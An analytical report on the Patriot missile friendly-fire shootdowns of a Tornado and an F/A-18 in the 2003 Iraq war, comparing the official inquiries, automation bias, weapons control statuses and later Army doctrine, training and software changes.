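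Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges but had no Mode 1 codes loaded, perhaps because its poor communications made the codes hard to obtain. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor. Their absence may have made little difference that night, since a power failure that disabled Mode 4 could have disabled Mode 1 as well.

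The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery that had voice and data links, and could not see the wider air picture. The British describe the battery as operating autonomously, but this is a looser use of the term than the U.S. Army's because the crew still had radio contact.

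The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures. The planners who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would probably fly. The board thought the jet might have taken a different route if they had.

Accounts of how long the crew had to decide differ widely. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the jet. Hawley's 2007 study for the Army Research Laboratory puts the decision at less than 10 seconds. These figures may cover different parts of the engagement, and the three minutes could include the missile's flight. The difference matters because the British board believed that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

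### The missing status and mode

The Cove is also the source for the claim that the battery was at weapons tight. The Ministry of Defence does not mention a weapons control status, and no public official document appears to confirm one. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter embedded with another Patriot battalion, reported in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that Patriots were at "weapons free." Riggs took this to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. But that describes delegated engagement authority, which a battalion can hold under any weapons control status, so the two accounts may not conflict.

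For the Tornado, the answer changes little. The crew fired in self-defense, which all three statuses allow.

It is also unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic." In *Patriot Wars*, a memoir of more than 35 years' work on the system, Hawley (2017) says that after this loss commanders found a way for batteries to "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that they were already using it. A crew can still stop a launch in automatic mode, so the Ministry's account might fit either mode.

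### Two findings about the Tornado

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), investigators found no negligence and nobody was charged or disciplined.

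The RAF's board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement for self-defense. It listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions for pilots flying without IFF.

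The two countries' investigators shared information, and the RAF board had witness statements from both sides, so the American and British findings probably do not differ because of the evidence. The American finding mostly addresses whether the crew broke a rule, while the British one explains how a crew could kill two allies without breaking any. Central Command was right that the transponder mattered, since the RAF board also believed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But transponders often failed, as the Defense Science Board later confirmed, and the Army's rules let a crew treat a friendly aircraft that did not reply as an incoming missile.

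The British board made 12 recommendations. The published ones include research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the staffs who plan airspace use and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added three more:

- Every aircraft should exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after takeoff.
- The Tornado's cockpit warning should cover every kind of IFF failure.
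- Planners should look for ways to improve liaison between the services at the air operations center.

The only published recommendations on Patriot itself are for British officials to send the Americans the full report and follow up on what they did about it. Most of the contributory factors were outside British control.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Soon afterward, a Patriot radar near Najaf in Iraq locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* dates this to one day after the Tornado loss. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly study of software in military accidents, and SpaceNews, a trade publication, both put it two days after. The Tornado was lost on March 23 local time but March 22 GMT, so both counts can give March 24, and the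 discrepancy may come from confusing the two time zones.

According to Trench Art, the Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known the radar was American. A press article reposted in the AI Incident Database also says the pilot assumed it was an enemy radar. Riggs, who was with the battery, recalled seeing a flash of white light and thinking Iraqi mortars were attacking. It is not publicly known whether the pilot asked controllers about the radar first.

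The pilot had some reason to worry about Patriot too. Trench Art quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, in which he writes that many allied pilots believed Patriot threatened them more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile did. When a Patriot radar locked onto them, some pilots maneuvered hard, dropped strips of radar-reflecting material and called the AWACS radar planes to have the battery break its lock. Another F-16 pilot was openly pleased that one fewer radar could target them.

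The battery's weapons control status, mode of control and software mode remain unpublished, but none of them would have changed what happened. A control status does not stop a radar from tracking a friendly jet, and it did not apply to the pilot's shot at a ground target.

### The F/A-18

Patriot missiles hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18C near Karbala on April 2, killing the 30-year-old Navy pilot. In his last e-mail home, White had named American Patriots among his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a page that users can edit, gives the time as 00:45 local time on April 3. That was 21:45 GMT on April 2, so the dates probably agree. Central Command at first said that White was on a bombing run, as CBS News reported, but it later found that he was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty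 Hawk*.

After the Tornado loss, according to Hawley, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a second look at each target.

According to Central Command's summary of the shootdown, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's Information and Coordination Central, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the other crews more confident that the track was a missile. The center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

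Hawley gives a different version of the order. The battalion's tactical director, the officer running the air battle, said, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. Riggs, citing unnamed Army sources, also reported that an order to bring up the launchers set off an automatic launch.

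Hawley's version is probably more accurate, because Hawley had read the Army's inquiry documents for the laboratory's assessment, while Central Command released only a summary. It also explains how a safeguard against automatic launches could lead to one. Commanders had relied on standby to allow time for judgment, but once that pause ended, the software could fire without a separate order.

Central Command concluded that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the command's investigators had found violations of standard launch procedures. Central Command's published summary did not specify them. An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

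### A missile that did not exist

Central Command said the crews had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley later gave a different account, in which interference between radars created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor flew toward that track, switched on its own seeker to find the target, and found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, better software for telling jets from missiles might not have saved White, because the system never picked his jet as the target.

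In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Theodore Postol explained how such a false track might arise. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. According to Postol, two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode can produce a false target when one receives the echo of the other's pulse. A timing error of 100 microseconds would shift the target's apparent position by about 15 kilometers, since a pulse travels 30 kilometers out and back in that time. If the error kept changing, the false target would appear to move, perhaps as fast as a missile.

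Postol called this an informed guess, but it fits Hawley's account. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that Postol also saw a fault in the interceptors, which had turned sharply to reach aircraft far from the paths of their supposed targets. An older PAC-2 missile, which explodes near its target, hit the Tornado. Two newer PAC-3s, which strike the target directly, hit the F/A-18.

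Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks during the war, and they had also appeared before the invasion. In Kuwait, he saw soldiers watching what looked like an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army briefing, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for practice.

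Crews must have rejected nearly all of those hundreds of tracks. This one was more convincing because several batteries were following it, it did not look like the earlier false tracks, and the display showed it landing on the second battery's position. But if radars working close together caused the error, the batteries' agreement was weak evidence, because the same fault could have affected them all.

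Riggs's sources also described a near miss the same night. A battery about 100 miles farther south saw the lead aircraft in White's flight change on its display from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to check the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White lost contact with its battalion and then saw 15 apparent missiles at once. It had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did not.

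Riggs reported that none of the data recorders in that battalion were working, so it was nearly impossible to reconstruct the engagement accurately. That may be one reason the official summary does not explain why the crews saw a missile.

### The Army's human-performance assessment

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defense branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation." Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading inquiry documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train and operate.

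Vane was reacting partly to the rate of friendly fire, which the Army gave as 18 percent of engagements. That figure follows from Hawley's count, in which American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also reports nine intercepted Iraqi missiles, and six more that crews did not engage because of where they were going to land. *Machine Failing* puts friendly fire at 25 percent, or three of 12, but its total includes the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired.

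The percentage is high largely because Iraq launched so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas and the crews had made the same two mistakes, the percentage would have been about 2 percent. It measures how often a Patriot launch in this war was a mistake, and is a poor measure of the danger to any one flight.

The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made over decades. Hawley (2017) says that engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It began relying on that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and was confident afterward, but according to MIT Technology Review, a congressional panel later concluded that Patriots had destroyed at most four of 47 Scuds.

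From then on, Hawley found, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Its training did not warn them about the classification errors that tests had revealed. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines and tended to put inexperienced people in important control-station positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

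The team recommended that the Army rethink how crews, software and headquarters share the work, so that soldiers really decide whether to fire, and that it develop crews with much more expertise. Hawley had warned the Army about automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the assessment he wrote partly supported his earlier view. But the British board had also criticized how Patriot crews were trained to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions.

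*Machine Failing* argues that better crews probably would not have helped much, because the IFF problems left operators so little time and information to overrule the software. It mainly blames how the Army and Raytheon developed the system, since soldiers' experience reached the designers too late to change the basic design. This explanation fits the Tornado quite well, since the crew had about a minute and no IFF reply. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because the officers farther south looked at their data and did not shoot, which suggests that a skeptical crew with a little more time can catch this kind of error. The two explanations are also compatible, because crews can only doubt the software if its designers give them something to check it against.

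### The Defense Science Board

In June 2003 Michael Wynne, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the board's study, according to SpaceNews. The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published an unclassified summary in January 2005, in which it called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success." Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

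The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and its task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS planes did not adequately share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone." Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

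Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the main fighting, against nine engagements of ballistic missiles, which the board gives as a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimates that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The total would have been about 2.5 million if every flight had passed every unit. The true number was lower because many flights never came near most of the units, and the board does not say how many did. With so many opportunities for error, even a very rare one was likely to kill someone. The two shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,500 flights.

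The board made these main recommendations:

- Find and fix the problems with Mode 4.
- Add other protection for friendly aircraft, such as safe corridors for their return.
- Improve how air defense systems share information.
- Give operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, with new software, displays and training to match.
- Keep Patriot strong while the Army gradually brings in components of its planned replacement, the Medium Extended Air Defense System.

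The full report is classified, but Hawley quotes a passage that also calls for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises."

Giving operators more control may conflict with Patriot's main job. The board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. Such attacks would leave a battery less time for human checks. SpaceNews quoted Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, who thought operators could have more say without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation worried about changes that would slow down future operations, and said Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Raytheon's spokesman said the report had confirmed that the system performed as designed, but the board considered the design a poor match for the conditions.

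### Would a different order have saved the aircraft?

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each change, made on its own, would have prevented each incident.

| Change | Tornado | F-16's attack on the radar | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Semi-automatic mode | Uncertain | No | Probably |
| Working communications | Probably | Perhaps | Probably not, because the battalion's links were already working |

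**Weapons hold** would probably not have prevented either shootdown, because it permits crews to fire in self-defense or on orders from above. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired in self-defense. In the F/A-18 shootdown, one of the batteries tracking the apparent missile near Karbala also believed that it was the target, and the battalion gave the order that led to the launch. Standby was in one way stricter than weapons hold, since it physically prevented any launch, even in self-defense, but the F/A-18 was still shot down as soon as the battalion lifted it.

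An order alone could have protected the Tornado only by taking away the Patriot crew's right to fire in self-defense. The Air Force did this after the second shootdown, when, according to Hawley, it required its specific authorization for every Patriot launch. That rule would probably have saved the Tornado, but it would also have left the battery almost no time to defend itself against a real missile. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles after the change, so the rule was never tested against one.

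In Hawley's version of events, semi-automatic mode would probably have stopped the launch that killed White. The tactical director's order would only have prepared the launchers, and someone would have had to order the engagement separately. Before that, a crew member could have checked whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The crews were confident and believed they had only seconds, so they might still have fired. If Central Command is right that the center deliberately ordered a launch, the mode would have made much less difference.

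In the Tornado shootdown, a person may already have been making the decision to fire. Even if the battery was in automatic mode, the crew had learned to trust the system's classification, which indicated that the battery was under attack. Tighter classification criteria would have been a better remedy, because the Tornado might then never have appeared as a missile.

The British board thought that a crew with a wider air picture would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado, ZG710, as a friendly jet with broken IFF. According to The Cove, its companion had a working transponder, and air traffic control had cleared ZG710 to land. Someone in the system therefore knew it was friendly, and a full data link might have passed that information to the battery. The crew had only about a minute, so the information would have had to appear on their display without anyone asking for it.

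Near Karbala, the links between Patriot units spread the mistake. Crews at each battery and at the battalion's center could see that the others had the same track, which made them all surer of it. Data from an AWACS plane or a Navy ship might have helped, since those radars would not have shared the interference between the Patriots, but the board found that the services were a long way from combining their radar data. The F-16 pilot needed to know where the Patriot batteries were, or to be in radio contact with a controller who did.

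A working transponder would almost certainly have saved the Tornado. No published investigation has found that White's transponder had failed, and according to Hawley, a working one would not have helped him because the crews were aiming at a false track, with no aircraft there to reply.

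## What did Army doctrine change after 2003?

Commanders restricted Patriot launches during the 2003 war, and the U.S. Army later changed how it supervises engagements and trains crews. The three weapons control statuses seem to have changed least. No published recommendation called for rewriting them, and the Army's 2020 field manual takes their definitions from joint doctrine without connecting them to the 2003 shootdowns.

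### Restrictions during the war

Commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby after the Tornado loss, but Patriot missiles still hit the F/A-18 eleven days later. According to Hawley, the Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging without its specific approval, even in self-defense.

Trench Art also reports that commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable than encrypted IFF.

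| Measure | Timing | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, software in automatic mode | After the Tornado loss | The software could fire as soon as someone returned a launcher to ready |
| Air Force approval for every launch, even in self-defense | After the F/A-18 loss | A ballistic missile could land before approval arrived |
| No fully automatic launcher modes | No exact date | A crew could still approve a launch at a wrongly labeled track |
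| Unencrypted IFF | No exact date | It works only if the battery has the codes |

The evidence for the ban on automatic modes is thin. *Trench Art* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth's *The Unseen War* on pilots' fear of Patriot but gives no source for the ban. No official text of the order appears to be public, and Hawley does not mention one. If commanders had issued the ban before April 2, the batteries near Karbala were disobeying it when they shot down the F/A-18. It makes more sense as a response to that loss, and *Trench Art* places it afterward. The ban may also be another description of the Air Force's restriction, since a battery that needs approval for every shot cannot let its software launch on its own.

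Automatic mode was already an obvious possible cause of the Patriot's friendly fire. In April 2003, Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon weapons tester, predicted that the Pentagon would look closely at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

The order on IFF made identification more reliable but somewhat less secure, because an enemy can copy an unencrypted reply more easily. It also depended on the batteries having the codes, and the battery that shot down the Tornado did not have them.

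None of these measures changed a weapons control status. The Air Force's restriction changed who could authorize an engagement, and it was stricter than weapons hold because even a battery at weapons free could lack permission to fire at a missile diving on its own radar.

Hawley says the Air Force had in effect taken Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get approval to fire. In January 2017, almost 14 years after the emergency measure was imposed, he wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept engagement authority for any Patriot shot.

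### The manuals before and after the war

The Patriot units' manual was ten months old when the invasion began. *Army Field Manuals*, a list on the defense website GlobalSecurity.org, dates *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* to May 13, 2002. The Army could not blame the shootdowns on an outdated manual, and US Central Command found that the crew that hit the Tornado had followed existing procedures.

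The table lists publications from both sides of the war that bear on how air defense units control their fires.

| Publication | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* | October 2000, replacing a 1984 edition | Army air defense weapons and equipment |
| Procedures shared by several services | January 2001 | Coordination between the joint air operations center and the Army's theater air defense command |
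| *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* | May 2002 | How Patriot units fight |
| Brevity codes | February 2002, then June 2003 | Standard radio words for all services |
| Procedures shared by several services | October 2004 | Integrated air defense systems |
| *Air Defense Artillery Brigade Techniques* | 2016 | Brigades and their fire control officers |
| *Countering Air and Missile Threats* | 2017, then 2023 | Joint doctrine, including the three statuses |
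| *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* | November 2015, December 2020 and August 2025 | The Army's main air defense manual |

Dates alone cannot show that the shootdowns prompted a revision. For example, the services reissued their brevity codes nine weeks after the F/A-18 loss. The edition they replaced was only 16 months old and had appeared a year before the war, so they may have been updating the list on schedule.

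The Army said it rewrote its main air defense manual in 2020 to prepare units for large-scale combat in contested airspace, against threats that American forces had not faced for 25 years. It also organized the manual by level of command, whereas earlier editions were organized by weapon system. Neither the Army's explanation nor the manual's rules on controlling fires mentions the 2003 shootdowns. The manual treats fratricide as a permanent risk that makes control of fires a "top priority."

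A bookseller's listing for the U.S. Army's August 2025 edition gives its length (208 pages) and intended readers but not its definitions, so this report compares the 2020 edition's rules with what happened in 2003.

The clearest Army document drawn from the shootdowns was a slide presentation on fratricide in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned produced it in July 2003, while the Army was still withholding details of the incidents. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the presentation covered two of the Patriot incidents and rated electronic identification of aircraft as having "low reliability." Commanders can act on such a briefing at once, but it does not bind units as doctrine and orders do.

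### Why the definitions were an unlikely target

The U.S. Army's 2020 definitions of weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fighters from other services work under the same statuses, so the Army could not sensibly change the wording by itself. It writes its own definitions for orders about its own equipment, such as engage hold.

The names of the statuses have not changed. Accounts of the 2003 war already refer to weapons tight and weapons free. The Army's 2020 text does not trace the history of the definitions, so it cannot show whether the Joint Chiefs made minor wording changes after the war. But there is little evidence that the shootdowns led to any rewriting. The RAF's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board concentrated on IFF, communications, airspace planning, training and software. Hawley does not mention the statuses when he describes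 what the Army changed after the war.

New wording would probably not have saved either aircraft. Even if the Joint Chiefs had already limited weapons tight to targets *positively* identified as hostile, the crew that shot down the Tornado would still have had the right of self-defense. The word "positively" might not even have excluded the software's label, because doctrine counts "physics-based" techniques as positive identification. A label based on a track's speed, height and angle of dive could arguably qualify.

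Even a crew that applied the 2020 rule carefully could have made the same mistake in the F/A-18 case, because the false track near Karbala appeared to have the kind of trajectory the Army wants crews to look for when identifying ballistic missiles.

### Comparing the 2020 rules with 2003

| Subject | What happened in 2003 | What the Army wrote in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal status | Accounts give weapons tight for one battery and weapons free for Patriots generally | Weapons tight |
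| Self-defense | The Tornado's attackers fired in self-defense, and the Air Force later withdrew that right | Commanders must protect their forces against attack, and every weapons control procedure allows for it |
| Lost communications | The British called the Tornado battery autonomous although it had a radio relay | Autonomous operations begin only when a unit has lost voice, data link and text chat |
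| Identification | The battery relied on its own software's label for the Tornado | The highest headquarters able to manage the battle normally keeps identification authority |
| Automatic mode | Batteries near Karbala used it for ballistic missiles | Crews can exempt a single track with an engage hold order |

The Army's 2020 rule on self-defense is hard to reconcile with Hawley's statement that the Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot in 2017. The manual may set a general rule that commanders in some theaters tighten. Or the Air Force may have quietly given back the right of self-defense and kept control of all other shots, which would fit the Army's remark that Patriot units normally need an order to engage aircraft. A battery commander would have to check the theater's rules of engagement to find out which applies.

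The Army's 2020 rule that units should plan independent backup communications is relevant to the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado. A good plan might have exposed the weakness earlier, but without the missing equipment, the battalion would still have had to delay putting the battery into action or accept the risk.

The 2020 identification rule would help only if crews followed it when they thought they were under attack. A crew that sees an anti-radiation missile on its display has a right to respond immediately, and the Army does not say in the rule whether the crew must first ask anyone to confirm the label.

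The U.S. Army's rules of engagement contain no general restriction on automatic mode. They mention it only in the definition of engage hold, which allows for Patriot and THAAD operating in that mode. The Army does not specify there which targets justify automatic mode or whose permission a crew needs to use it. Those limits may appear in theater instructions or in restricted manuals for each system, but the wartime ban that Trench Art describes did not become a rule in the Army's main air defense manual.

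The Army once had such a rule, in its first guidance for Patriot crews in 1984. The Army had kept the feature partly for extreme situations in a war with the Soviet Union. Earlier studies that Hawley worked on had found the mode unsuitable against aircraft because its rules were "brittle," meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

### More supervision from outside the battery

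According to Hawley, the Army modified Patriot's kill chain (the sequence of people and decisions between detecting a target and firing at it) to add oversight of engagement decisions. He does not say which people or steps it added.

Fire control officers are the most visible form of this oversight in the later manuals. The U.S. Army's 2016 manual on brigades has a separate appendix on their mission, their organization, and how they exchange information with other services. By 2020 the Army described a team of three, made up of a fire control officer, a control assistant and an operations assistant. The team works around the clock and needs access to the senior weapons officer at the host headquarters.

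The Army does not present these officers as a response to 2003, and it was working on the problem before then. Its January 2001 procedures covered coordination between its theater air defense command and the air operations center. The later manuals may therefore describe an existing arrangement in more detail, or one that the Army strengthened after the war.

Near Karbala, a fire control officer with data from an AWACS plane might have questioned the false missile track, but only if the battalion had asked before it brought the launchers to ready. The officer could have done much less for the Tornado, because a warning would have had to go through the neighboring battery's radio within about a minute.

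The Army has also assigned interface control officers to its theater air defense commands, air defense brigades, corps and divisions, where they work with a joint counterpart to connect the services' networks. But the Army acknowledged in 2020 that its ability to connect different systems was "somewhat limited," because each had its own interfaces. It was developing the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System to join its sensors, launchers and command posts in one network. The Defense Science Board had called for better sharing of air defense information almost 16 years earlier.

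The 2020 manual also requires the Army's theater air defense command to identify the airspace control measures that best suit its missile units, advise the area air defense commander on them, and keep coordinating as the situation changes. This rule comes close to addressing the RAF board's complaint that planners had not considered the Patriot batteries when they wrote the Tornado's return procedures. If staffs follow it, someone who knows the batteries' positions will help plan the routes. However, the Army does not mention the British finding, and the rule does not require a safe corridor for returning aircraft.

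### Training

According to Hawley, perhaps the most important change after the war was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added incidents like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track.

These changes addressed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer in place of one's own judgment. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation in nuclear forces, quotes Army researchers who concluded that Patriot crews had "ceded" responsibility for control to the machine. It also says that people kept final authority to fire in both shootdowns. This conflicts with Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which an officer asked only for ready launchers and the software fired.

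The remedy depends on which account is correct. If people approved both launches, a ban on automatic mode would not have prevented either, and the Army mainly had to teach crews to doubt the display. If the software launched at the F/A-18 on its own, the Army also needed a rule on when to allow automatic launches, and crews needed to know at all times which mode the system was in.

Hawley thinks the training reforms did not go far enough. The Army did not substantially lengthen the training of individuals or units. It mostly added new material to old courses and did not adopt the new methods that specialists had recommended. Soldiers still left the control station before becoming truly proficient, because the Army's usual personnel practices kept rotating them through jobs.

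Crews that practice the 2003 incidents may still be slow to question kinds of error they have not seen. A crew that has studied the Tornado case, for example, may be quick to question only whether a track descending toward an airfield is really an anti-radiation missile. Hawley reports that crews kept having incidents like those of 2003 during operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when testers departed from the script.

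Alertness is also hard to teach. When Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory for help, he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant through so many uneventful hours. People who monitor a machine also lose track of what it is doing, so they are slower to notice a fault and to step in. Simulators help somewhat, but they can't easily reproduce the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to overrule the system.

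### Software

The Army has upgraded Patriot's software since 2003, but Hawley still saw the same basic weakness in 2017. He described automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode." Crews could let the system run or stop it, but they had few decision leverage points, his term for points at which operators can influence an engagement while the system carries it out.

A Patriot crew might have more control over automatic fire if it could write its own rules for it, as the crew of a Navy Aegis ship can. For example, it could forbid automatic launches at anything that might be a jet heading for a particular runway. The crew would have to choose such limits beforehand, and an attacker could try to exploit them.

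Hawley blames the Pentagon's way of buying weapons for the slow progress. Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and most serious evaluation happens just before major decisions, when the design is nearly complete. By then, the program rarely has the time or money to rethink how operators and software share the work. Hawley saw the same pattern in programs for Patriot's successors. The Cove, the Australian Army website, describes the underlying problem in its first lesson from the Tornado case, which is that an automatic system works within the parameters people give it.

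It is not publicly known whether the Army narrowed its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which mattered most in that case. The Army has good reason to keep these criteria secret, since an enemy who knew the required speed or dive angle could design an attack to fall outside them.

### Recommendations and visible results

The table matches the main recommendations and criticisms after 2003 with later developments. A match does not prove that one caused the other.

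| Recommendation or criticism | Source | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix IFF Mode 4 | Defense Science Board | NATO now requires the newer Mode 5, though Denmark and the Netherlands had not finished installing it by 2024 |
| Plan return routes with the batteries in mind | RAF board | The Army's theater air defense command advises on airspace measures |
| Set up safe return corridors | Defense Science Board | No new rule that refers to 2003 |
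| Share air defense information better | Defense Science Board | Interface control officers, and a common command system still in development in 2020 |
| Give operators more oversight and control | Defense Science Board and Army Research Laboratory | More supervision of engagements, but automatic mode was still mostly all-or-none in 2017 |
| Train crews on surprises | Defense Science Board | Crews study incidents like those of 2003, but unscripted tests still caused errors |
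| Develop more expert crews | Army Research Laboratory | No visible result by 2017 |
| Tighten the criteria for anti-radiation missiles | RAF board | No visible result |
| Bring in parts of Patriot's planned replacement | Defense Science Board | The Army was still relying on Patriot in 2020 |

The Army made more visible progress on adding people, procedures or lessons to the existing system than on redesigning the system or keeping soldiers longer in the same job. Part of the record is secret, so some recommendations on software may have led to changes that outsiders cannot see.

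The table also leaves out the Air Force's control over Patriot launches. This was the most forceful response to the shootdowns, and none of the boards had recommended it.

### Hawley's later judgment and the Army's response

By 2017 Hawley was less optimistic about highly automated weapons than when he began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He thought that mistakes like those of 2003 would always be possible and that Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organizations. These are groups, such as air traffic controllers and submarine crews, that rarely fail at dangerous and complicated work. They stay wary of their own equipment and look for errors while they are still small.

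Hawley was particularly doubtful about the Pentagon's demand for "positive human control" of automated weapons, a term he says nobody has clearly defined. He cites a law on missile defense in space and the upper atmosphere that required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for a launch. He says Patriot has worked under a similar requirement for about 20 years, with little effect on how the Army designs or uses the system. Officials could claim to meet the requirement by having someone sit at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

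Hawley wants the Army to keep using automation. A crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles could not handle each one by hand, and operators who distrust the system too much could let some through. He wants users to accept that the system makes mistakes, learn from experience when to trust it, and practice on difficult cases. He also wants developers to test designs with expert crews early enough to change them.

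Some of his colleagues in the Army agreed with him. After the war, he gave the officer who had led the inquiry a copy of his unpublished 1992 paper on automation. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The Army Research Laboratory published a version of the paper in 2005.

The Army does not appear to have publicly answered Hawley's 2017 criticisms. In its 2020 manual, it tells air defense commanders to train their subordinates to realistic standards, which Hawley would presumably welcome. But the Army wants this training to help crews cope with a flood of information and make decisions faster. It describes the software as a set of decision aids, and its advice on decision making is about processing what the aids show quickly enough. Hawley would put more emphasis on checking whether the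 aids are right.

Hawley's evidence is limited because he wrote in a personal capacity, gave no error rates, and was arguing for a position. He had also led the Army's effort to improve crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. His reports from the operational tests are his strongest evidence, because crews were still making these errors after the Army had added the 2003 incidents to their training.

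## Does a restrictive status prevent friendly fire?

A restrictive weapons control status protects friendly aircraft when the shooter doubts a target's identity, but much less when the shooter is sure of a wrong identification. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea because its crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, probably with a single fighter. All eight crew members in the two incidents survived. Press accounts do not give the weapons control status in either case, so its role can only be judged from what the shooters believed.

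### The Gettysburg's five minutes

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the warships sailing with it. On December 21, 2024, the carrier launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

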